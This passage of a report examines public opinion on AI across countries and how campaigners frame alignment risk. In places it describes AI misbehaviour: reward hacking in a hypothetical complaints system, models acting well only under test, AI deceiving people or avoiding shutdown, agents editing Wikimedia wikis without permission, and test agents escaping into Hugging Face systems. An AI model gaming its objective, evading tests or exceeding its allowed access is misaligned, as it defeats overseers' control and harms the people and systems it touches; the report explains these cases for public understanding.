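Chinese researchers have studied a narrower question. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran seven online experiments with 260 to 322 people each. Participants read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. Some then saw a list of industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics, sales and education. Others saw the same list with a percentage between 7% and 10% beside each industry, adding up to 58%.

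The percentages made AI seem less threatening in all seven experiments. In the second, for example, average perceived threat was 4.86 on a 7-point scale after the plain list and 4.27 after the list with percentages. Wu and colleagues think that people treat each industry on a plain list as more evidence that the job losses will happen, but that people who see several small percentages average them, which gives another small number.

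The result held when the researchers used only two categories, 28% for services and 30% for everything else, and even when the version with percentages predicted slightly more total job losses (59%). But the effect appeared mainly among people who are comfortable with ambiguous information.

In the sixth experiment, the researchers also measured support for AI research, including public funding for it. Support averaged 5.25 among people who saw percentages and 4.68 among those who saw the plain list, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People who saw percentages also supported AI research more in industries the text had not mentioned. Lower perceived threat statistically accounted for only about a quarter of the difference in overall support, so the percentages must also have worked in another way.

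The sixth experiment's result is consistent with the American robot video experiment, in which people who felt more threatened supported robotics research less. This is some evidence that the link between feeling threatened and opposing research also exists in China. But neither experiment measured support for testing laws or a pause.

The wording may also have confused people. In the English translation, the text states that about 8% "of jobs replaced by AI" will come from logistics. The industries' shares of replaced jobs should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 58%. Anyone who noticed this might have found the forecast less credible and therefore less threatening, even without averaging.

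The experiments can't show whether forecasts of job loss alarm people at all, because everyone read one. In the first experiment, a third group saw only the 58% figure and felt about as threatened as people who saw the plain list. The percentages apparently reassured people, while naming industries did not alarm them further. Campaigners might therefore weaken a warning by adding detailed figures to make it more convincing. This pattern probably has little to do with China, since earlier research found a similar one in responses to descriptions of an infectious disease.

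### The same message in more than one country

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment with politicians' speeches, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention about 8 points more in Italy than in Germany. If they divided their sample evenly, each group had about 950 people per country, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more between two effects, so the gap is suggestive at best. But if the speech might work four times as well in Italy as in Germany, both rich European democracies, there is little reason to assume it would work equally well in Germany and Nigeria.

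Such gaps may arise partly because people interpret a message in light of what they already believe. In an experiment in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people scientific information about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information made them less concerned on average, but changed their demand for policy in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs about the future of work.

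Starting attitudes matter to a campaigner because the same message could have opposite effects in two countries, even if pessimists in both respond alike and optimists do too. In an invented example, a text lowers support for a policy by 6 points among pessimists and raises it by 6 among optimists. Average support would fall by 3 points in a country where three-quarters of people are pessimists and the rest are optimists, and rise by 3 if those shares were reversed.

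### Where different publics start

Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries in early 2025 shows how much countries differ in their existing awareness of AI and attitudes toward it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much people had heard about AI and whether its growing use in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The table shows some of the results. The last column is what remains after adding up the published answers, including people who were equally concerned and excited.

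| Country | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 10% | 5% |
| Argentina | 24% | 39% | 13% | 7% |
| Mexico | 19% | 35% | 13% | 5% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 32% | 14% | 5% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 17% | 9% |
| South Africa | 30% | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 16% | 26% |
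| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 22% | 1% |

In these figures, concern about AI varies within the Global South. Brazilians were about as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned, although far fewer of them had heard a lot about AI. Indians were less than half as likely as Brazilians to be mainly concerned, and people in South Korea, a rich country, were the least likely of all. India's figure is low partly because many people gave no answer, but even among those who did answer, about 26% were mainly concerned, half the American share.

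The best source on support for policy, as distinct from concern about AI in daily life, is Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people online how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India, though the average was above the midpoint of the scale in every country. A campaign for regulation would therefore have more room to raise support in South Africa and India than in Britain.

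In the same study's conjoint experiment, people chose proposals meant to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation. This figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China, it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072), and because the sample was large (about 2,000 people each making nine choices), any real preference there is probably small. People in China were among the most likely to say AI needs regulation, but they apparently cared nearly as much about the rules promoting innovation as about safety, so support for "regulation" does not necessarily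 mean support for safety policy.

People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms' rules. This seems to conflict with AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), an online survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. In all six countries, people opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted government to decide when AI is safe.

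However, AlgoSoc asked people whether they agreed with statements, while Lundgren and Tallberg made them choose who should develop the rules. A Brazilian might oppose leaving AI unregulated but still think that engineers at technology firms would write better rules than officials. A campaign in Brazil might therefore find it harder to win support for a new government agency than for mandatory standards.

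AlgoSoc also asked people to pick three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in every country. People in Denmark and the Netherlands put national security ahead of economic well-being, while people in Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United States did the reverse. The split doesn't follow national wealth, and it doesn't show that messages about the economy would work better in Brazil than in Denmark.

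### Hope and fear at the same time

Two surveys of 37 countries, published less than a week apart in September 2026, seem to conflict on how people worldwide feel about AI. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern, though worry is high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But Pew Research Center found that more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

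Both can be right, because Gallup asked about feelings and Pew asked for a prediction. A student in Lagos might enjoy using AI and still expect it to eliminate office jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise found excitement and nervousness nearly equal worldwide, often in the same people. People in countries that pollsters call optimistic may therefore still believe campaigners' warnings.

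Fear of losing jobs to automation is common in both rich and poor countries. The International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, report that about 60% were worried on average. The share ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, and was 68% in the United States. The interviews ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the differences between countries may reflect how much AI had improved by the time each took part.

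Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in worry about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. The rest was between people in the same country. National averages can still differ widely, as they do for Finland and the Philippines, but knowing someone's country helps little in predicting that person's answer. A campaigner in Manila may learn more from differences between age groups or occupations than from the national average.

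Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, studied fear of losing jobs to AI and robots in Latin America. They analysed answers to the Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, from more than 48,000 people in 16 countries between 2017 and 2023. Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear. This supports the Inter-American Development Bank researchers' plan to check whether their headlines affect educated and less educated people differently. But the latest answers date from 2023, when many people had yet to try a chatbot.

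### The race between nations, seen from outside

Framing AI as a race between nations is likely to work differently in countries that aren't leading it. An American who hears that safety rules would let China win can feel that their own side would lose, while a Kenyan or an Indonesian may see a contest between two foreign powers.

Many people outside the United States and China trust neither country with AI. In the 25-country survey, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. Indonesians and South Africans trusted China more than the United States. In Pew's 2026 survey, so did people in many countries, including Pakistan and Malaysia, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). A warning that China might win the race might not persuade these audiences.

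International rules may also appeal more outside the countries leading in AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. That is plausible, but the study included only two leading AI powers, so any other difference between China and the United States and the other five countries could explain the result equally well.

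A registered trial could show how people respond to information about geopolitical competition over AI. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to recruit 3,500 to 4,000 people, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, and randomly assign them to a control group or one of six texts. One text covers geopolitical competition and the unequal distribution of AI capacity between countries. The others cover job losses, new job opportunities, biased algorithms, privacy and how to use AI. Outcomes include support for regulating AI, promoting it and international cooperation.

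The trial usefully measures support for regulating AI separately from support for promoting it, because someone who learns that a few rich countries control AI might want global safety rules but might equally want their own government to build AI faster. The registry lists no results, although the study was due to end in July 2026, and the researchers haven't said publicly which countries it covers. Each of the seven groups would have about 500 to 570 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 or 9 percentage points for a policy that half of people support. Dividing the groups by country would leave too few people to compare.

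### Why attitudes differ

In many poorer countries, a large share of people work informally, without a contract or social insurance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), an economic study of Latin America, points out that informal workers are less exposed to AI, which protects them from displacement but also cuts them off from productivity gains. Informal workers such as street vendors may therefore have little reason to fear AI. Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in middle-income countries are less likely than people in high-income ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and informal workers' lower exposure could help explain this difference.

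But informal work can't be the whole explanation. It is common in both Brazil and India, yet Brazilians are far more concerned about AI. It is also common in the Philippines, where worry about jobs was the highest in the 29-country survey. Informal work may matter more for which policies people want than for how worried they are. A law that makes firms keep their workers doesn't help someone who has no employer, so a job-loss warning might lead informal workers to prefer subsidies. The Latin American experiment could test this if its questions about occupation distinguish formal from informal jobs.

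People in poorer countries may also care about dignity and purpose at work, not only wages. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. In all four countries, a majority were strongly motivated by aspects of work other than money, such as purpose, community and status. High- and low-income workers were about equally likely to value their work for such reasons. Messages that present AI as a threat to human worth might therefore appeal to people in India too, although Jacobs did not test any messages and India was the only country from the Global South.

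Lundgren and Tallberg suggest another possible explanation, that Chinese and Indian respondents put less weight on safety because they want growth driven by technology. Their study did not test this, and Brazilian respondents, who also have reason to want growth, showed a clearer preference for safety. People who hope for growth may still want rules. When respondents rated individual proposals, even the proposals aimed at innovation scored above the midpoint on average across the seven countries. A campaign in India might do better to argue that testing makes AI reliable enough for hospitals and banks to adopt than to present safety and progress as opposites, but nobody seems to have compared the two messages there.

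Trust in government could raise or lower support for AI rules. People who trust their government may expect rules to work, and the experiment with hopeful and fearful articles suggested that this belief matters. Or they may assume that the government already has AI under control. In Pew's 25-country survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. India's high trust and relatively low support for regulation fit the second explanation. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI across their seven countries. The Indian trust figure may also be inflated, because it comes from face-to-face interviews, in which some people may hesitate to criticise the government.

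The effect of exposure to AI is harder to work out. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". But using AI may not cause this fear. In Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, using ChatGPT made British participants less likely to see AI as a serious threat. In Pew's 25-country survey, people who were online almost constantly were more excited about AI than others in the same country.

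A pattern between countries can be the opposite of the pattern within them. Heavy users of AI may be the most enthusiastic people in every country, while people in countries with many heavy users are more worried overall for other reasons, such as having more office jobs to lose. If so, campaigners in Kenya or India can't count on wider use of AI to raise public worry to American levels.

### People whom online surveys miss

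Some of the apparent differences between countries may come from who answers the questions. All the non-Western experiments described here recruited people online, as did the seven-country study. Its researchers matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and education, but less educated Indians on an internet survey panel, for example, are unlikely to be typical of less educated Indians. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, so it could reach people without internet access.

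Online polls that miss poorer and less educated people could understate concern about AI while overstating support for regulating it. In the seven-country study, support for regulation rose with education and income, so a sample without these people probably overstates support. In Pew's survey, less educated people were generally more concerned about AI, so the same sample would understate concern. The poorest people in India or South Africa may therefore be more worried about AI than online polls suggest, but less supportive of regulation.

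It is harder to predict how these people would respond to a campaign. In Pew's survey, only 46% of Indians and 48% of Kenyans had heard at least a little about AI. People with no opinion might be easy to persuade, because they have no earlier belief to defend and support has plenty of room to grow. But the claim that AI will soon outperform humans may mean little to someone who doesn't know what AI is. A radio campaign in rural Kenya would have to explain the technology first, and describing it as a tool or a rival could shape many listeners' first opinion of it.

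## How to explain alignment risk without misleading people

Alignment risk comes from how companies build AI systems. Engineers let a system attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, rather than writing its goals line by line. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. Suppose a company trains an AI to handle complaints and scores it on how many it closes. The AI may learn to solve customers' problems, or to close complaints without solving them. Both habits can score well in training, so the company may not know which one the AI has learned until customers ring back.

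A more capable system can find more ways to score well that its makers never thought of. If it can recognise a test, it may behave well only during tests. A mismatch between what a system is scored on and what its makers want might only annoy customers in a complaints department, but it could do far more damage in a system that runs a power grid or writes the code for its own successor. These failures don't require an AI that is conscious, dislikes people or wants to beat them. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are.

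### What each frame gets wrong

Describing AI as a rival correctly conveys that a capable system can act against people's interests and be hard to stop, but it misleads by suggesting that the system is hostile or wants to win. The complaints AI, for example, has no opponent. People who expect a hostile machine may trust a polite and helpful one too easily. Or they may dismiss the whole risk on the grounds that machines have no desires, as some of Wilson's friends and family did.

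The tool frame correctly makes people responsible for AI, but it suggests that they reliably control it. Many Americans already think so. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5% of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. The survey's introduction may have encouraged that answer, because it had just described generative AI as "a tool". In the same question set, 65.3% agreed that the systems should be responsible for the consequences of their decisions. At least 6.8% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which would mean holding AI systems responsible for doing what humans told them to do.

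Many people don't know the facts that make alignment risk plausible. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, just under half of American adults knew that AI can already deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can take steps to avoid being shut down. Of those who knew most about what AI can do, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. Knowledge may not cause the concern, since the groups also differed in age and education.

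*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that they split along similar lines, with one camp seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Campaigners can't assume that an audience will work this out without an explanation.

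Job-loss messages describe a different problem from misalignment. An AI can replace an accountant while doing exactly what its makers want, and a misaligned AI may be too unreliable to replace anyone. The national-race frame is misleading in a less obvious way, because it implies that the winner will control the AI, when the danger is that nobody might.

Warnings about extinction describe a possible result of alignment failure but often leave out the cause. In November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, launched an advertising campaign against it. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's video never defined superintelligence or explained why it would threaten anyone. Most viewers already agree that extinction would be bad, so an emotional appeal about extinction alone gives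 them no new reason to oppose superintelligence. A commenter replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of AI killing everyone. Neither had tested the video on viewers.

A better word than "tool" may be "product". In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (Kendall-Taylor, 2026), the chief executive of the FrameWorks Institute recommends "product" because people know that companies make products and governments regulate them. He argues that when policymakers attribute emotions and motives to AI systems, they look for ways to punish the systems or keep them out, and neglect the companies. "Product" also suits alignment risk, because a product can have a defect its maker didn't intend or notice. But he advises then explaining that creators and data are biased, which would lead an audience towards audits for discrimination, and those might not reveal a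 system with the wrong goal. An explanation that avoids all talk of goals would also leave out what can go wrong.

### One finding, four messages

A small incident shows how much framing can add to the facts. In October, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on his blog that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had found evidence that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had edited its wikis without authorisation. Some of the edits were on "sandbox" pages, which exist for practice. Willison's best guess is that most of the activity came from agents being trained to do research tasks.

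The incident is an alignment failure only if the agents' makers did not intend the edits. That seems likely, because researching a question doesn't normally involve editing a wiki, but the edits don't prove it. The messages in the table are invented.

| Frame and message | What is accurate | What it implies without evidence | Policy it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival: "AI agents are moving in on the encyclopedia that humans built." | Agents acted without the site's permission | The agents wanted to displace people or take control | A ban or pause on AI that acts by itself |
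| Tool: "Somebody pointed a research tool at the wrong website." | People built and ran the agents and are responsible for them | The agents did only what someone told them to, so better instructions would solve the problem | Penalties for careless users |
| Job-loss: "AI agents are already editing Wikipedia. Your desk is next." | Agents can edit web pages | The edits were good enough to replace a person's work | Retraining, or limits on replacing staff |
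| Extinction: "Today they ignore a website's rules. Tomorrow they escape human control for good." | Agents crossed a limit that people had set | The same fault will grow into a catastrophe | A pause, or strict tests for the most powerful models |

Each message contains something true but naturally leads readers to a wrong conclusion, so checking its individual facts would not catch the problem. The tool message, though the calmest, may be the most misleading about alignment risk because it rules out the possibility that the agents did something nobody asked for.

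A more accurate version might read: "Companies train AI agents to finish tasks, but can't be sure what else the agents will do along the way. Some agents, probably in training, edited Wikimedia's wikis without permission. Edits to a practice page do little harm, but the same behaviour could do a lot of harm in a bank or a hospital. Outside experts should therefore test agents before release, and companies should report incidents like this one." This version calls for testing and reporting, and makes clear that the harm was small. It is also the longest of the five, which makes it the hardest to fit on a poster.

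### The dial tests of July and August 2026

A real incident was also part of the best-received argument in two rounds of dial tests by Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for businesses and advocacy groups. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The argument that worked with all four had this order:

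1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as an example of emerging problems.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening people by itself.
4. Government measures to reduce the risks.

Engagious had planned from the start to win trust with present concerns before turning to catastrophe. In the first round, it supported the warning about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious cited the incident instead, which most participants had not heard of. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect", as dangers that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed possible.

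The summary doesn't include the sponsor, group sizes or dial scores, so outsiders can't judge what "sizable" means. The incident was also one of several changes between rounds. The second script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, which scored much better, especially with liberals. Any of these changes could have helped. "Dehumanising" was also the closest the script came to the identity threat in the rival frame, so its success is tentative evidence that a message about human worth can work without presenting machines as enemies.

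Belief in catastrophic risk rose, but support for policy apparently did not depend on it. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently. This doubt matters because the experiment with hopeful and fearful articles suggested that people support rules more when they expect them to work.

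Engagious also tested a techno-optimistic script from the opposing side, but acknowledged that many of the script's arguments were weak. A skilled opponent might have focused on China. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

Focus groups can't show how a message would affect the whole public. These groups left out moderates, who may be the people a campaign most needs. Participants hear one another, so one confident speaker can change several answers, and without a control group nobody knows what they would have said after a different script. If each round had four groups of ten people, the formula given earlier implies that researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 31 percentage points or more between rounds, even with random assignment. Focus groups are good for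 finding lines that people think are confusing or absurd before a campaign pays to broadcast them. A randomised experiment could then give half of a large sample the full script and the other half the same script without the incident, and ask both halves about testing laws.

### Who people believe

Replacing three executives with an incident also changed the messenger. In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. The table shows percentages from Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

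| Country | Someone like me | Friends and family | Scientists or AI researchers | Chief executives | Government leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78 | 69 | 72 | 54 | 38 |
| China | 87 | 88 | 87 | 83 | Not asked |
| Germany | 62 | 60 | 55 | 33 | 29 |
| UK | 68 | 71 | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| US | 68 | 71 | 53 | 27 | 24 |

Only about a quarter of Americans trusted chief executives, which may be why warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did little to persuade conservatives. Listeners may also take executives' warnings about their own products as boasts about how powerful those products are, although they may find the warnings credible because the executives seem to have nothing to gain.

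*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports a 19-country survey of 6,300 people by the media-analysis firm CARMA, in which academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives were again among the least trusted. The most trusted group probably differs because CARMA asked only about public figures, such as academics, regulators and journalists, and did not offer friends as an option.

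Neither survey asked specifically about AI risk, but Bryson Gillette's asked whom Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies ranked highest. One in five respondents trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact. The people most worried about AI may therefore be among the hardest for experts to reach. A study co-authored by researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, though their views of AI scientists are less politicised.

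Trust in a messenger may matter less than these surveys suggest. Brodeur and colleagues randomly attributed their texts about AI and the environment to either a scientist or a journalist. The attribution had a clear effect on only one of many outcomes, interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge. The content of the text affected support for regulation more than the messenger did. But both messengers were strangers to the participants, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the same words from someone they know.

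Campaigns that want to sound like "someone like me" often use influencers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups have backed influencers' videos. People trust friends partly because friends have nothing to sell. A paid video that hides its sponsor exploits that trust even if its script is accurate, so viewers should be told who paid for it.

### Persuasive or accurate

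Campaigners can sometimes be both accurate and persuasive. The Hugging Face incident was true, and it seems to have persuaded people better than the names of famous executives did. But campaigners can still claim too much from a true story. This one shows that AI agents can get past safeguards, not that they will cause a catastrophe, and Engagious' description of it as "science fiction becoming science reality" blurs that difference.

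The harder choice is whether to use fear of job loss to win support for rules against catastrophe. There is a respectable case for doing so, since the fear is reasonable and campaigners need not say anything false. Laws usually pass because people with different motives want the same thing, and people don't generally consider a coalition dishonest for that reason. Supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration range from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, and the Inquirer points out that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Trippenbach and colleagues would add that the same audits and testing powers could help address both job loss and catastrophe. And if the danger is as great as campaigners believe, losing a vote by insisting on an argument that exactly matches the policy's purpose could do far more harm than winning with one that matches it loosely.

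The objection is that the message misleads people about what the rules do. Someone who hears that AI will take millions of jobs, and then that Congress must pass a testing law, will reasonably conclude that the law protects jobs. That conclusion may be false even if both statements are true. The Engagious script runs this risk, though it does tell listeners about the catastrophe its measures are meant to prevent. It opens with jobs, children, privacy and data centres, but only one of its six measures, giving citizens more say over data centres, clearly addresses any of these concerns. The other five would not save an accountant's job: government testing, incident reports, the kill switch, tighter export controls on chips, and freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing.

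Coalition members' different motives don't excuse misleading voters. Bannon and Sanders can read a declaration before they endorse it, but a voter who sees a thirty-second advertisement has only the impression it leaves. Misleading voters could also weaken later campaigns to strengthen the rules, which will need the same people's support. If the law passes and the layoffs continue, people who supported it to protect their jobs may decide that AI rules don't work.

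A fair test is whether supporters would still support the law after hearing exactly what it does. To run this test, researchers could show everyone a job-loss message and a proposed testing law, tell a random half that the law would not prevent layoffs, and compare support. If 70% supported the law without the correction, researchers would need about 1,320 people in each half to detect a 5-point drop. A small drop would mean that campaigners could be candid without losing much support. There is some reason to expect a small drop, because participants in the first round of dial tests liked the measures even when they doubted the catastrophe.

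If the drop in support were large, the honest remedy would be to change the proposal as well as the advertisement. A bill that combined safety testing with wage insurance or retraining would give people who fear for their jobs something they asked for. Campaigners could then talk about jobs and catastrophe together, as long as they said which part of the bill addressed each.
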